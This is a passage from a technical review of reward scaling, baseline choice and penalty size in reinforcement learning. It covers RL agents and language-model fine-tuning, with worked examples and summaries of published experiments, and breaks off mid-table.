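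The simulations in *Small steps no more* show the same trade-off. Each run had a million rounds and four options, with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, -0.1 and -0.4 and little noise. All ten runs converged at learning rates of 1 and 10. One of the ten was still far from the best reward at the end with a rate of 100, and three were with a rate of 1,000, although the successful runs ended much closer to the optimum than at lower rates. The earlier theory guaranteed convergence in this problem only below a rate of about 0.00007. So the safe rates from theory can be far lower than necessary when rewards aren't very noisy, though ten runs are too few to detect a failure rate of a few per cent.

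### Rescaling tools and what they do to spacing

Designers often can't choose a good scale in advance because they don't know what scores the agent will reach. In Atari games, for example, the maximum possible returns range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in VideoPinball (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*). Several tools adjust the scale automatically, and some also change the spacing.

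Reward clipping is the crudest method. Researchers training Atari agents have typically limited the reward at each step to between -1 and 1. Atari rewards are whole numbers, so this keeps the sign of each reward and erases its size. Collecting five items worth 10 points each then earns 5, while collecting one item worth 200 points earns 1, so the agent learns to prefer the five items even though they add less to the game score. Clipping changes only rewards outside the limits, so limits of ±1 leave the coding rewards of 1, 0.8 and -1 unchanged. If the rewards are first multiplied by 10, the same limits turn 10, 8 and -10 into 1, 1 and -1, and the partly correct program earns as much as the correct one.

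*Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025) uses looser limits. In its language-model training, correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones earn -1, and an exploration term then adjusts these rewards. Limits of ±3 keep that term from dominating while leaving room for differences between answers.

PPO code commonly scales rewards by a running standard deviation. As Engstrom and colleagues describe it, the code keeps a discounted running sum of rewards, tracks the standard deviation of that sum, and divides each new reward by that standard deviation without subtracting the mean. At any moment this divides all rewards by the same number and preserves their spacing, but the divisor changes over time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for each success, the scaled reward is about 14 if successes occur once in 10,000 steps and about 1.4 if they occur once in 100. The scaling therefore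 increases the reward for rare successes, although a later clip at ±10 partly removes the increase. The drawback is that it also amplifies small, meaningless variations in reward when nothing else is happening.

DreamerV3, an agent that learns by predicting the outcomes of its actions, uses a scale that avoids this drawback. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) defines the scale as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns. Sullivan and colleagues explain that the method smooths this distance over time and divides by it only when it is greater than 1, so it never magnifies small returns. This allows the same entropy weight to be used across tasks with very different rewards. The method also preserves the relative spacing of returns, but extreme returns can remain very large. If 1% of attempts earn 1,000 and the rest earn 0, both percentiles are 0 and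 the rare reward is used at full size. Once more than 5% of attempts succeed, the distance between the percentiles jumps to 1,000, and the scaled reward gradually falls to 1 as the smoothed distance catches up.

Other methods leave the rewards unchanged and transform the value function's targets. PopArt rescales these targets as their range changes and adjusts the network's last layer to preserve its existing predictions. DreamerV3's symlog transform compresses the targets logarithmically, turning 10 into 2.4 and 1,000 into 6.9, and is reversed before advantages are computed.

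Soft actor-critic, an algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy (the policy's randomness), can tune its entropy weight, called the temperature, during training. The designer sets a target entropy, and the algorithm raises the weight when the policy's entropy is below the target and lowers it when the entropy is above. If all rewards grow tenfold, the weight eventually grows tenfold too, so the policy's randomness then depends on the target rather than the size of the rewards.

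### Experiments on reward size

In an early study on simulated robots, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues multiplied the rewards by different constants when training DDPG, an algorithm that trains a deterministic policy to score well on a learned value function. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, factors below 0.01 stopped the agent from learning. Factors of 1 and 10 often worked well, whereas several earlier papers had used 0.1. The results varied across tasks and changed when they added layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. This suggests that the sensitivity came largely from training deep networks on badly scaled targets, and not from exploration alone.

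*Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning* (Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani, 2020) tested extra penalties on a simulated robot arm that had to slide an object to a target and received -1 per step until it succeeded. Adding a further -5 on about half of the unsuccessful steps gave the best success rate, and adding it more often made results worse. The extra penalties also widened the gap between the rewards for success and failure, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of overall reward size. All training runs used a single random seed.

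Engstrom and colleagues tested running reward scaling together with three other details of PPO code, in all 16 combinations, on two simulated walking tasks. Scaling was necessary for the highest rewards they reached. They tuned the learning rate separately for each combination, which should have made up for the lack of scaling if scaling only changed the effective learning rate. More likely, scaling helps by adapting during training and by keeping the value function's targets in a manageable range. Standard PPO also outscored a version without all nine code-level details, by 3,292 to 2,735 on Walker2d and 806 to 674 on Humanoid, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaling.

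In the largest of these tests, Sullivan and colleagues added DreamerV3's techniques to PPO on 57 Atari games and 35 control tasks. The techniques made little difference to Atari scores when rewards were clipped. Without clipping, they recovered most of the performance that PPO otherwise lost, though simple clipping remained slightly better. Symlog, which acts on the value function, contributed by far the most. Percentile scaling helped slightly without clipping and hurt slightly with it. The modified agents did worse on the control tasks, whose returns already lay between 0 and 1,000. Clipping may still be harmful on other tasks because it erases differences in reward size. Most Atari games apparently don't require those differences, but a task with a deliberate partial reward may depend on them.

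*Zero Collapse* (2026) shows that the size of updates still matters. It examines policy-gradient agents whose reward falls to near zero and stays there, in an environment where the reward changes abruptly. REINFORCE agents with a fixed step size collapsed. With an adaptive step size and smoother policy outputs, all of them held a reward of around 20 at the two larger update scales. With the same changes, an actor-critic agent, which learns a value function alongside the policy, still collapsed in two of three runs at the middle scale and in all three at the largest. At the smallest scale, it kept learning in all three runs. Three runs per setting are too few to give reliable proportions, but several agents collapsed only after reaching substantial rewards, so good early results don't show that a scale is safe.

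*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) provides the most direct test for language models. The prompt states a target p, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above p. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer, and −p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer, which is −0.11 for a target of 0.1 and −9 for a target of 0.9. Multiplying all three rewards for a prompt by the same positive number doesn't change when the model should answer. But if that number differs between prompts, neither Adam nor a new learning rate can cancel its effect.

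He and colleagues multiplied the rewards by (1 − p)^b, which leaves them unchanged at b = 0 and gives every target a total range of exactly 1 at b = 1. They used group means as baselines but didn't divide by the standard deviation, which would have removed most of the differences in size. The results for a model with 4 billion parameters were:

- At b = 0, the model learned early to decline more often at higher targets, but its rate of declining fluctuated sharply. The range of rewards is nine times as large at a target of 0.9 as at 0.1, so prompts with high targets can dominate the gradient.
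- At b = 0.5, the model learned to distinguish the targets only late in training.
- At b = 1, it behaved almost the same at every target.

The final method raised b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The resulting model declined about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Overall test scores differed little between choices of b, so the scale mainly affected how stable training was and how well the model followed the target.

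The same imbalance can arise in any run that mixes tasks. If rewards go up to 10 for programs and up to 1 for mathematics answers, for instance, the programs can dominate the shared updates. Putting both on the same range is a sensible start, but the failure at b = 1 is a reason to check each task separately afterwards, because equal ranges can still leave the reward gap between two outcomes too small for the model to learn an important distinction.

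## Where to put zero among the reward levels

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes how far each sample moves the policy, while adding a constant to every reward can also change the direction. If failure scores 0 and success scores 1, failures don't change the policy in a plain update without a baseline. If failure scores 10 and success scores 11, the update from each sampled failure makes that failure more likely.

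Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the average update, because it is equivalent to using a baseline of -10. This holds only for a constant that every output receives, not for a penalty on particular actions.

### A two-action example

Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B, and B always pays 1 more than A. Both start at 50%, the learning rate is 0.1 and there is no baseline. The table gives B's probability after a single sample:

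| Rewards for A and B | If the agent samples A | If the agent samples B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 and 11 | 26.9% | 75.0% |
| -11 and -10 | 75.0% | 26.9% |
| -0.5 and 0.5 | 51.2% | 51.2% |

In every row, B's logit rises by an average of 0.05 relative to A's. But with rewards of 10 and 11, the first update gives whichever action the agent sampled about three quarters of the probability. If that action is A, the next sample will probably be A too. In 37% of runs, the first two samples are both A, which raises A's probability to 82%.

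Rewards of -11 and -10 make the first update exactly as noisy as rewards of 10 and 11 do, because they produce the same two results equally often. The second update differs. If B's probability has reached 75% and the agent samples B, rewards of 10 and 11 raise that probability to 84%. Rewards of -11 and -10 lower it to 65%, so the agent keeps trying both actions.

With zero halfway between the two rewards, both samples move the policy towards B by the same amount. At the start of training, subtracting the policy's average reward from the rewards in any other row gives the same result.

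### Committal baselines

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls a policy's behaviour committal when the baseline is low and non-committal when it is high. With a low baseline, most advantages are positive, so the policy quickly settles on whatever it happens to sample. With a high baseline, most advantages are negative, so the policy keeps moving away from its recent choices.

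Most of the analysis uses natural policy gradient, a variant that, for a softmax policy, divides the update for a sampled action by that action's probability. This removes the plain method's slowdown as an action's probability approaches 1. The natural version learns much faster when gradients are exact, but it is more vulnerable to an unlucky start.

Policy-gradient training can provably fail permanently, even in a very easy problem. If two actions give rewards of 1 and 0 with no noise, and the baseline is any fixed number below 0, then at any constant step size there is a positive probability that the agent chooses the worse action forever.

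The proof multiplies the probabilities of choosing the worse action at each step. With a baseline of -1, a step size of 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, these probabilities are 50%, 73%, 84%, 91%, 94% and so on. They approach 100% so quickly that their infinite product is about 24% instead of zero. Roughly one run in four therefore never tries the better action. In Chung and colleagues' simulations with a baseline of -1, the share of runs that settled on the worse action was 5%, 14% and 22% at three increasing step sizes.

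Variance reduction, the usual explanation of baselines, can't account for this. Chung and colleagues raised or lowered the minimum-variance baseline by 0.5, which increases the variance equally either way. The test problem had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy chose the best one only 0.6% of the time. All 15 runs with the raised baseline reached the best action. Some runs with the lowered baseline got stuck on the 0.7 action, as did some with the minimum-variance baseline.

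A baseline between the best and second-best rewards is safe in this problem, even though its variance is higher. Only the best action then has a positive advantage, so every sample makes the best action more likely. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient with such a baseline converges to the best action with probability 1.

The same pattern appeared in a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the furthest room. Low baselines made the policy nearly deterministic early in training, and with the lowest baseline the agent ended up with a policy that reached no goal. Agents trained with high baselines earned more reward, but their policies didn't fully converge.

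Even the plain method, which eventually converges, could stay near the worse action for a long time in experiments when the baseline was negative. Sampling from a separate policy that keeps trying every action, and reweighting the updates to correct for the difference, is a remedy that works with any bounded baseline. The lowest sampling probability can shrink during training, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of steps.

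### Why subtracting the average reward works

The standard baseline is the value baseline, which is the policy's current average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this baseline makes natural policy gradient converge to the best action with probability 1, given suitable learning rates. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance can't explain the convergence.

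The baseline works because it weakens the updates for an action that already has most of the probability. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a mediocre action has 99% of the probability. The policy's average reward is then almost equal to that action's reward, so the action's advantage is at most 0.01, and sampling it again barely raises its probability. Even if the agent samples nothing else for t steps, the combined probability of the other actions falls no faster than about 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually. Without a baseline, the combined probability of the other actions falls exponentially, its sum over all steps is finite, and the agent may never try anything else.

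As the better action gains probability, the average reward rises above the mediocre action's reward. From then on, sampling the mediocre action makes it less likely.

Eventual escape can still take a very long time. One simulation had 20 actions, with mean rewards of about 0.97 for the best and 0.95 for the runner-up. The best action gave a reward of either -2.03 or 3.97, and the agent initially chose the runner-up with 88% probability. Its expected reward stayed near 0.95 for about 8 million updates before it moved to the best action. The set-up was deliberately difficult, but it also helped the agent by using the true average reward as the baseline, which has to be estimated in a real run.

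### Learning from successes, failures or both

In language-model training with two reward levels and no baseline, the position of zero determines which answers the model learns from. It learns only from successes when the rewards are 1 and 0, only from failures when they are 0 and -1, and from both when they are 1 and -1. The expected gradient is the same in all three cases, except that it is twice as large with 1 and -1.

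Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs*, compared rewards of 1 and 0 with rewards of 0 and -1. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics problem, with one sampled answer per update and no baseline. With rewards of 1 and 0, a Llama model's success rate on the problem rose from about 10% to 100% in around 200 updates. With 0 and -1, the Llama and Qwen models never learned the problem, and their accuracy on other problems declined in almost every run.

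The two-action example doesn't show this, because lowering the probability of one action always raises the probability of the other. A language model can give a vast number of wrong answers, and lowering the probability of one mostly raises the probability of whichever answers were already common, which may also be wrong.

Pushing up a success has the opposite drawback. Suppose two correct answers, X and Y, have a probability of 10% each, and a single wrong answer has 80%. A learning rate of 1 makes the effect easy to see:

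- If the model samples X and gets an advantage of +1, the probabilities become 35.3% for X, 13.0% for Y and 51.7% for the wrong answer.
- If it samples the wrong answer and gets an advantage of -1, they become 12.6% for X, 12.6% for Y and 74.8% for the wrong answer.

The success raises accuracy far more than the failure does, but it also makes X 2.7 times as likely as Y just because X happened to be sampled. X is then more likely to be sampled and reinforced again. The failure makes both correct answers more likely by the same amount.

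Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that failures alone can be enough for a strong model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, using either only its correct answers or only its incorrect ones. They measured pass@k, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts:

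| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, failures weighted 10 to 1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the model trained only on successes does worse than the untrained model when given four or more attempts, a sign that it has lost some of its ways of solving problems, while training on failures keeps them. The AIME results are much less certain because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Results were similar for Qwen3-4B without its reasoning mode. Training only on failures brought its single-attempt MATH score to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO, while training only on successes didn't improve it.

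Zhu and colleagues offer three reasons why penalizing failures does so little damage. The update for a token shrinks when the model gives that token a very high probability, which protects basic grammar and vocabulary. The probability removed from a penalized token goes to alternatives that were already plausible under the model. Updates also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

The last row of the table uses rewards of 0.1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one, and *AGPO* (2026) also describes the method this way. Apart from their overall scale, these rewards are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 0 with a fixed baseline of 0.91.

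### Where the result does and doesn't hold

Later work confirms that training on failures preserves variety but disputes that it is sufficient. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan et al., 2025) repeated the comparison on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on both successes and failures worked better than training on either alone. Failures alone matched the pass@32 of DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, on the mathematics model, but not on the other two. Qwen3-8B-Base began producing garbled text when trained only on failures, and began guessing answers without working them out when trained only on successes. The third model, a distilled reasoning model, got worse when trained on either alone.

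Zhu and colleagues' 10-to-1 weighting beat GRPO by 2.0 to 2.8 points on average across five benchmarks, and DAPO by about 1 point. When Tang and colleagues varied the weights on the mathematics model, they got the best validation results by doubling the advantages for failures relative to those for successes, a much milder weighting than 10 to 1.

The model's starting ability also matters. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that failure-only training works on tasks where the model is already strong but doesn't noticeably improve it on logic tasks where it is weak, and that success-only training does better on those logic tasks. This fits the mechanism, since removing a wrong answer helps only if the model's next choices are good. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that within PPO and GRPO, the updates from failures don't steadily move the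 model towards its final behaviour, so results from failure-only training may not explain what failures do in a normal run.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Don't Let Gains FADE*. They trained models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on programming and software engineering, keeping the group mean as the baseline and multiplying only the negative advantages by a constant. Extra weight on successes made the policy's entropy collapse, and extra weight on failures inflated it.

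They trace part of this to the Adam optimiser. A token that the model never samples is pushed only indirectly, slightly down after each success and slightly up after each failure. These pushes cancel if the advantages in a group sum to zero, but a small upward push remains if failures have more weight. Under plain gradient descent, that push is negligible for a token with a tiny probability. Adam rescales each parameter's step, so it pushes all unsampled tokens up by about the same amount, including meaningless ones. This probably explains at least some of the garbled text that Tang and colleagues saw.

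Decugis and colleagues advise starting with equal weights for successes and failures, and weighting failures more heavily only if entropy collapses. They weighted failures 2 to 3.3 times as heavily as successes in their 7-billion-parameter runs, but only 1.25 times as heavily in their 32-billion-parameter run. They warn against treating entropy as a goal, because in their runs the model's output was less varied when entropy was higher.

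### Stale data

So far we have assumed that the model learns from answers it has just written. Large training systems often generate answers with an older copy of the model, because waiting for fresh ones leaves hardware idle. This is called off-policy training, and here the zero point affects the average update and even the final policy.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the plain update without any correction for the age of the data. Let μ(y) be the older policy's probability of output y, V_μ its average reward and b the baseline. For separate logits,

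expected change in the logit of y = learning rate × [μ(y) × (r(y) − b) − (V_μ − b) × π(y)].

With fresh data, μ equals π, b cancels, and the formula reduces to probability times advantage. With stale data, b remains. If b is below V_μ, the last term holds an output back more strongly as it becomes common, which lets several good outputs coexist. The term is zero at b = V_μ, and above V_μ it pushes the output up instead.

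Suppose the older policy gives a wrong answer 50% of the time and two correct ones, B and C, 30% and 20% of the time. The rewards are 0 and 1, so V_μ is 0.5. If training continues on this data until it converges, the result depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Final probability of B | Final probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy is perfect in all three cases, but at a baseline of 0.5 the policy no longer produces one of the two correct answers. This does no harm here, but if the older policy's most favoured output is only moderately good, the same process eliminates better ones. Arnal and colleagues prove that with a baseline below V_μ, each round of training on a fixed older policy raises the average reward or leaves it unchanged, though a very low baseline makes training slow. There is no such guarantee above V_μ.

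They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with rewards of 1 and -1, using responses generated by an older copy of the model that they updated only every 250 steps. The baseline was the group's mean reward plus an offset. Performance improved as the offset rose towards zero, but collapsed at zero and above. All seven Llama runs with an offset of zero collapsed, while an offset of -0.1 kept training stable. With rewards of 0 and 1, the equivalent of -0.1 is -0.05, because the gap between the rewards is half as large.

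Lowering the baseline adds the same positive amount to every advantage, so the model slightly imitates all of the older copy's answers, including the wrong ones. Both *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interpret this offset as a supervised term that keeps the policy near the data.

Zhu and colleagues put more weight on failures, but they train on fresh samples, whereas this advice is for samples from an older copy of the model. When a failure becomes so rare that it no longer appears in fresh samples, the updates against it stop. An older copy keeps producing that failure at the same rate, so training keeps lowering its probability long after the current model has stopped producing it.

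An independent comparison only partly supports a lower baseline. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), Arnal and colleagues' method averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics tests with stale data, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher than GRPO on four tests, including MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%), and lower on the other three, including AIME 2025 (14.2% against 18.5%).

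*ASymPO* (2026) points out that stale data can also make successes and failures contribute unequally to the loss, even when the baseline makes their advantages sum to zero. This happens because the current model's probabilities for the two kinds of answer have diverged. Another option, besides moving the baseline, is to correct for staleness differently in successes and failures, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* does.

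### Choosing the zero point

Without a baseline, reward levels that all lie far on one side of zero, such as 10 and 11, are a poor choice. For a pass-or-fail task, 0 for failure and 1 for success is a safer default than -1 and 1. At a success rate of 1%, rewards of -1 and 1 train the model almost entirely on failures, since 99 of every 100 samples lower the probability of the sampled answer, and this is risky for a weak model. Subtracting a running average of recent rewards is better than any fixed choice and takes almost no extra computation.

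The zero point makes no difference in GRPO or any other method that subtracts the group's mean reward. Rewards of 0 and 1, -1 and 0, or 10 and 11 give identical advantages. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so replacing rewards of 1 and -1 with 0.1 and -1 to emphasise failures has no effect. Emphasising failures requires weighting the advantages after the mean has been subtracted.

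A learned value function cancels a constant added to the rewards only after it has learned that constant, so rewards of 10 and 11 are strongly committal early in training, when the policy has learned least. A simple precaution is to measure the starting policy's average return and set the value function's initial output to that number, which would be -0.62 in the coding example. This doesn't change the rewards, so it can't change which policy is best. Errors in the value function also matter later in training. Decugis and colleagues expect overestimates of the success rate to inflate entropy and underestimates to drive the policy towards collapse.

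If the data is stale and the update doesn't correct for the staleness, the baseline should be slightly below the average reward of the policy that generated the data. Arnal and colleagues' offset, 5% of the reward range, is a reasonable starting point, but they tested it with very old data. It is best to give failures extra weight only when the samples are fresh.

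## How large a penalty can be before the agent stops trying

Unlike a constant added to every reward, a penalty lowers only some rewards, usually those for failures or particular actions, so it can change which behaviour training reinforces. An agent that hasn't yet learned a task fails most of the time, so a penalty for failure falls on most of its attempts. If doing nothing carries no penalty, the agent may learn to do nothing before it learns the task.

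### The break-even rule

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, pays R on success and costs P on failure, while not trying pays 0. The average value of an attempt is

v = pR − (1 − p)P,

which is positive only if

p > P / (P + R).

If the policy tries with probability q, its average reward is qv. Trying then has an average advantage of (1 − q)v, and not trying has one of −qv. Putting these into the earlier formula for expected logit changes gives

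expected change in (logit of trying − logit of not trying) = 2 × learning rate × q(1 − q) × v.

The direction depends only on the sign of v, so neither a better baseline nor a lower learning rate can reverse it.

With a reward of R = 1 for success and a penalty of P = 0.1 for failure, the break-even success rate is 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time loses an average of 0.045 per attempt, so training makes it try less, although a trained agent that succeeded 90% of the time would gain 0.89. If the success rate stays at 5% and the learning rate is 0.1, the probability of trying falls from 50% to 10% in about 1,500 samples. The agent makes only about 340 attempts in that time and succeeds in about 17, so it has very few successes to learn from.

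Solving for P gives the largest penalty at which trying still pays, pR/(1 − p). For R = 1:

| Current success rate | Largest penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |

If not trying gives a reward of B instead of 0, trying has a higher expected reward only when p > (P + B)/(P + R). If not trying gives 0 and an attempt incurs k penalties of size c whether or not it succeeds, instead of a penalty P for failing, the condition becomes p > kc/R.

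The analysis above assumes p is fixed, but training also reinforces successful attempts, so p can rise while attempts become rarer. An agent below break-even recovers if p passes the break-even value while the agent is still trying often enough to learn.

### The invisible path

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) found in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* that a very small penalty can stop learning altogether. Their agents have to cross a grid along an invisible path. An agent sees its own position and the goal, and any step off the path sends it back to the start. The path stays the same within an episode of up to 128 steps but changes between episodes, so the agent has to find each new path by trial and error, remembering where it stepped off.

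The experiment compared six network designs trained with recurrent PPO. Five have a memory that carries information from one step to the next, and the sixth, a control, has none. Each ran with ten random seeds for 20 million steps. The basic reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the penalty version also subtracted 1/128, or about 0.008, for each step off the path. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal late in training. E3B and NovelD are exploration bonuses, which add reward when the agent reaches unfamiliar situations.

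| Network | Basic reward | Basic + E3B | Penalty | Penalty + E3B | Penalty + NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 18% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| LSTM | 14% | 17% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 0% | 58% | 59% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 34% | 0% | 31% | 25% |
| No memory | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The penalty for falling is far too small to make staying put the better choice. With the E3B bonus, GatedDeltaNet agents fell about 7 times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.05, and reached the goal in roughly 60% of episodes. Malegaonkar and colleagues say that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because falls are avoidable. Strictly, that is true only for an agent that already knows the path, since one that has to find it will fall a few times.

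The agents without a bonus stopped falling entirely. They spent all 128 steps of each episode moving among familiar safe tiles. Their movement there was random, so the policy's entropy stayed high and would not have revealed the problem. The break-even rule explains this, because an agent that almost never reaches the goal has a p near zero, which makes almost any penalty too large.

Both bonuses got the agents moving again, although E3B's was 2.6 times the size of the penalty and NovelD's only 0.3 times. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus doesn't have to be larger than the penalty to work. This is plausible but not certain, because NovelD concentrates its bonus on first visits, when it may be more than 0.3 times the penalty.

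They also report that no agent without a bonus ever reached the goal under the penalty, while agents with one first reached it after 337 to 9,376 steps. That comparison is hard to interpret. With their settings (16 parallel environments and 512 steps in each), the first policy update comes after 8,192 steps, so the bonus can't have caused the 11 of 12 listed first successes that came earlier.

An exploration bonus can also be too large. With the basic reward, raising E3B's weight from 0.03 to 0.1 cut success to zero in both designs tested, though with only one seed each.

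### Paying for the wrong thing

Two other reward schemes show that frequent rewards don't necessarily help. In one, the agent received 0.1 for each step of progress along the path it had already confirmed. Without an exploration bonus, the success rate rose to between 26% and 75% in the five designs with memory. Adding the E3B bonus lowered it in four of them, for example from 75% to 61% for RetNet.

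The other version gave a distracting reward of about 0.0008 each time the agent returned to a tile it had already visited. Success rates in the designs with memory fell to between 2% and 7%. An agent that only revisited tiles could collect at most 0.1 per episode, a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal. But by the extended rule, with B = 0.1 and no penalty, looking for the goal yields more reward than revisiting tiles only if it succeeds more than about 10% of the time, and an untrained agent succeeds much less often than that. E3B brought RetNet and GatedDeltaNet back to 55% and 62%.

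### Why a similar charge did no harm elsewhere

In a second environment, the agent has to look at an object near its starting point, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at a junction. The penalty was 1/845 per move, the same share of the maximum episode length as before, but this time performance did not collapse. Without a bonus, GRU, LSTM and RetNet succeeded about 50% of the time with or without the penalty, the rate expected from guessing. GatedDeltaNet fell from 76% to 68% with the penalty and Mamba-2 from 86% to 79%, both well within the variation between seeds.

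The break-even rule explains this better than the lack of a penalty-free place to rest, which is the explanation Malegaonkar and colleagues give. If the walk to the junction takes 40 moves, the penalties total about 0.05, so an agent that earns 1 for a correct choice needs only a 5% success rate to break even, and guessing succeeds 50% of the time. The lack of a resting place is also doubtful, because their appendix lists a penalty-free action, "done", that would let the agent stand still indefinitely.

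Continuous Mountain Car, a much older test problem, has the same trap as the invisible path. A car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Reaching the flag gives a reward of 100, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1 times the square of the force applied, which lies between -1 and 1. An agent that picks forces uniformly at random for a full episode of 999 steps accumulates a penalty of about 33, so it averages a return above 0 only if it reaches the flag in more than about a third of episodes. Random pushes mostly cancel out and rarely get the car there, so the agent can learn to sit still for a return of 0, even though a good policy gets more than 90.

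### Language models that may decline to answer

For a language model, not trying can be the right choice. If a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", guessing is never worse than abstaining, so the model has no reason to admit uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes fixing this in tests by stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the scoring that He and colleagues later used in training. The designer chooses the threshold and uses the break-even rule to derive the penalty. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 75% gives 3 (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which doesn't fit their own formula).

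The threshold applies to a finished model in a test, but during training it also applies to the current model, which may be unsure of questions it could still learn to answer.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with GRPO on rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and -1 for a wrong answer, so answering breaks even at 50%. They also varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, with retrieved documents available:

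| Reward for abstaining | Break-even accuracy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| -0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Before training, the model answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly. When abstaining earned a reward of -1, the same as a wrong answer, the model almost completely stopped abstaining. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0 halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than four points. On a set of questions that hardly any method answered correctly, the model trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest.

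Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the size of the penalty cancels out in any group with only two distinct rewards. The exact value of each reward level therefore matters less here than it might appear from the table.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, used a version of GRPO without that division and tried much larger penalties. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 for a wrong answer:

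- With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time.
- With penalties of 1 to 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. The model abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones.
- With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles shot up to 97% around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300.
- With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

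The penalty of 20 made training collapse and kept it from finding a better policy that was within the model's ability. At that penalty, answering scores better than abstaining only if the model is right more than about 95% of the time. The model trained with a penalty of 10 was right more than 99% of the time when it answered. Scored with a penalty of 20, that model averages 0.559 per puzzle, while abstaining on everything earns 0.

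Even a penalty that works reduces correct answers. On difficult problems from the MATH dataset, Mohamadi and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut a larger model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but also cut its correct answers from about 89% to 63%.

### A direct test of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured a model's success rate first and then set penalties on both sides of break-even. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 70.1% of its attempted grade-school mathematics problems correctly, which puts the break-even penalty at 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. After 100 steps of training, abstention on new problems was as follows:

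| Penalty | Relative to break-even | Accuracy needed | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | one quarter | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.8 times | 65% | 3% |
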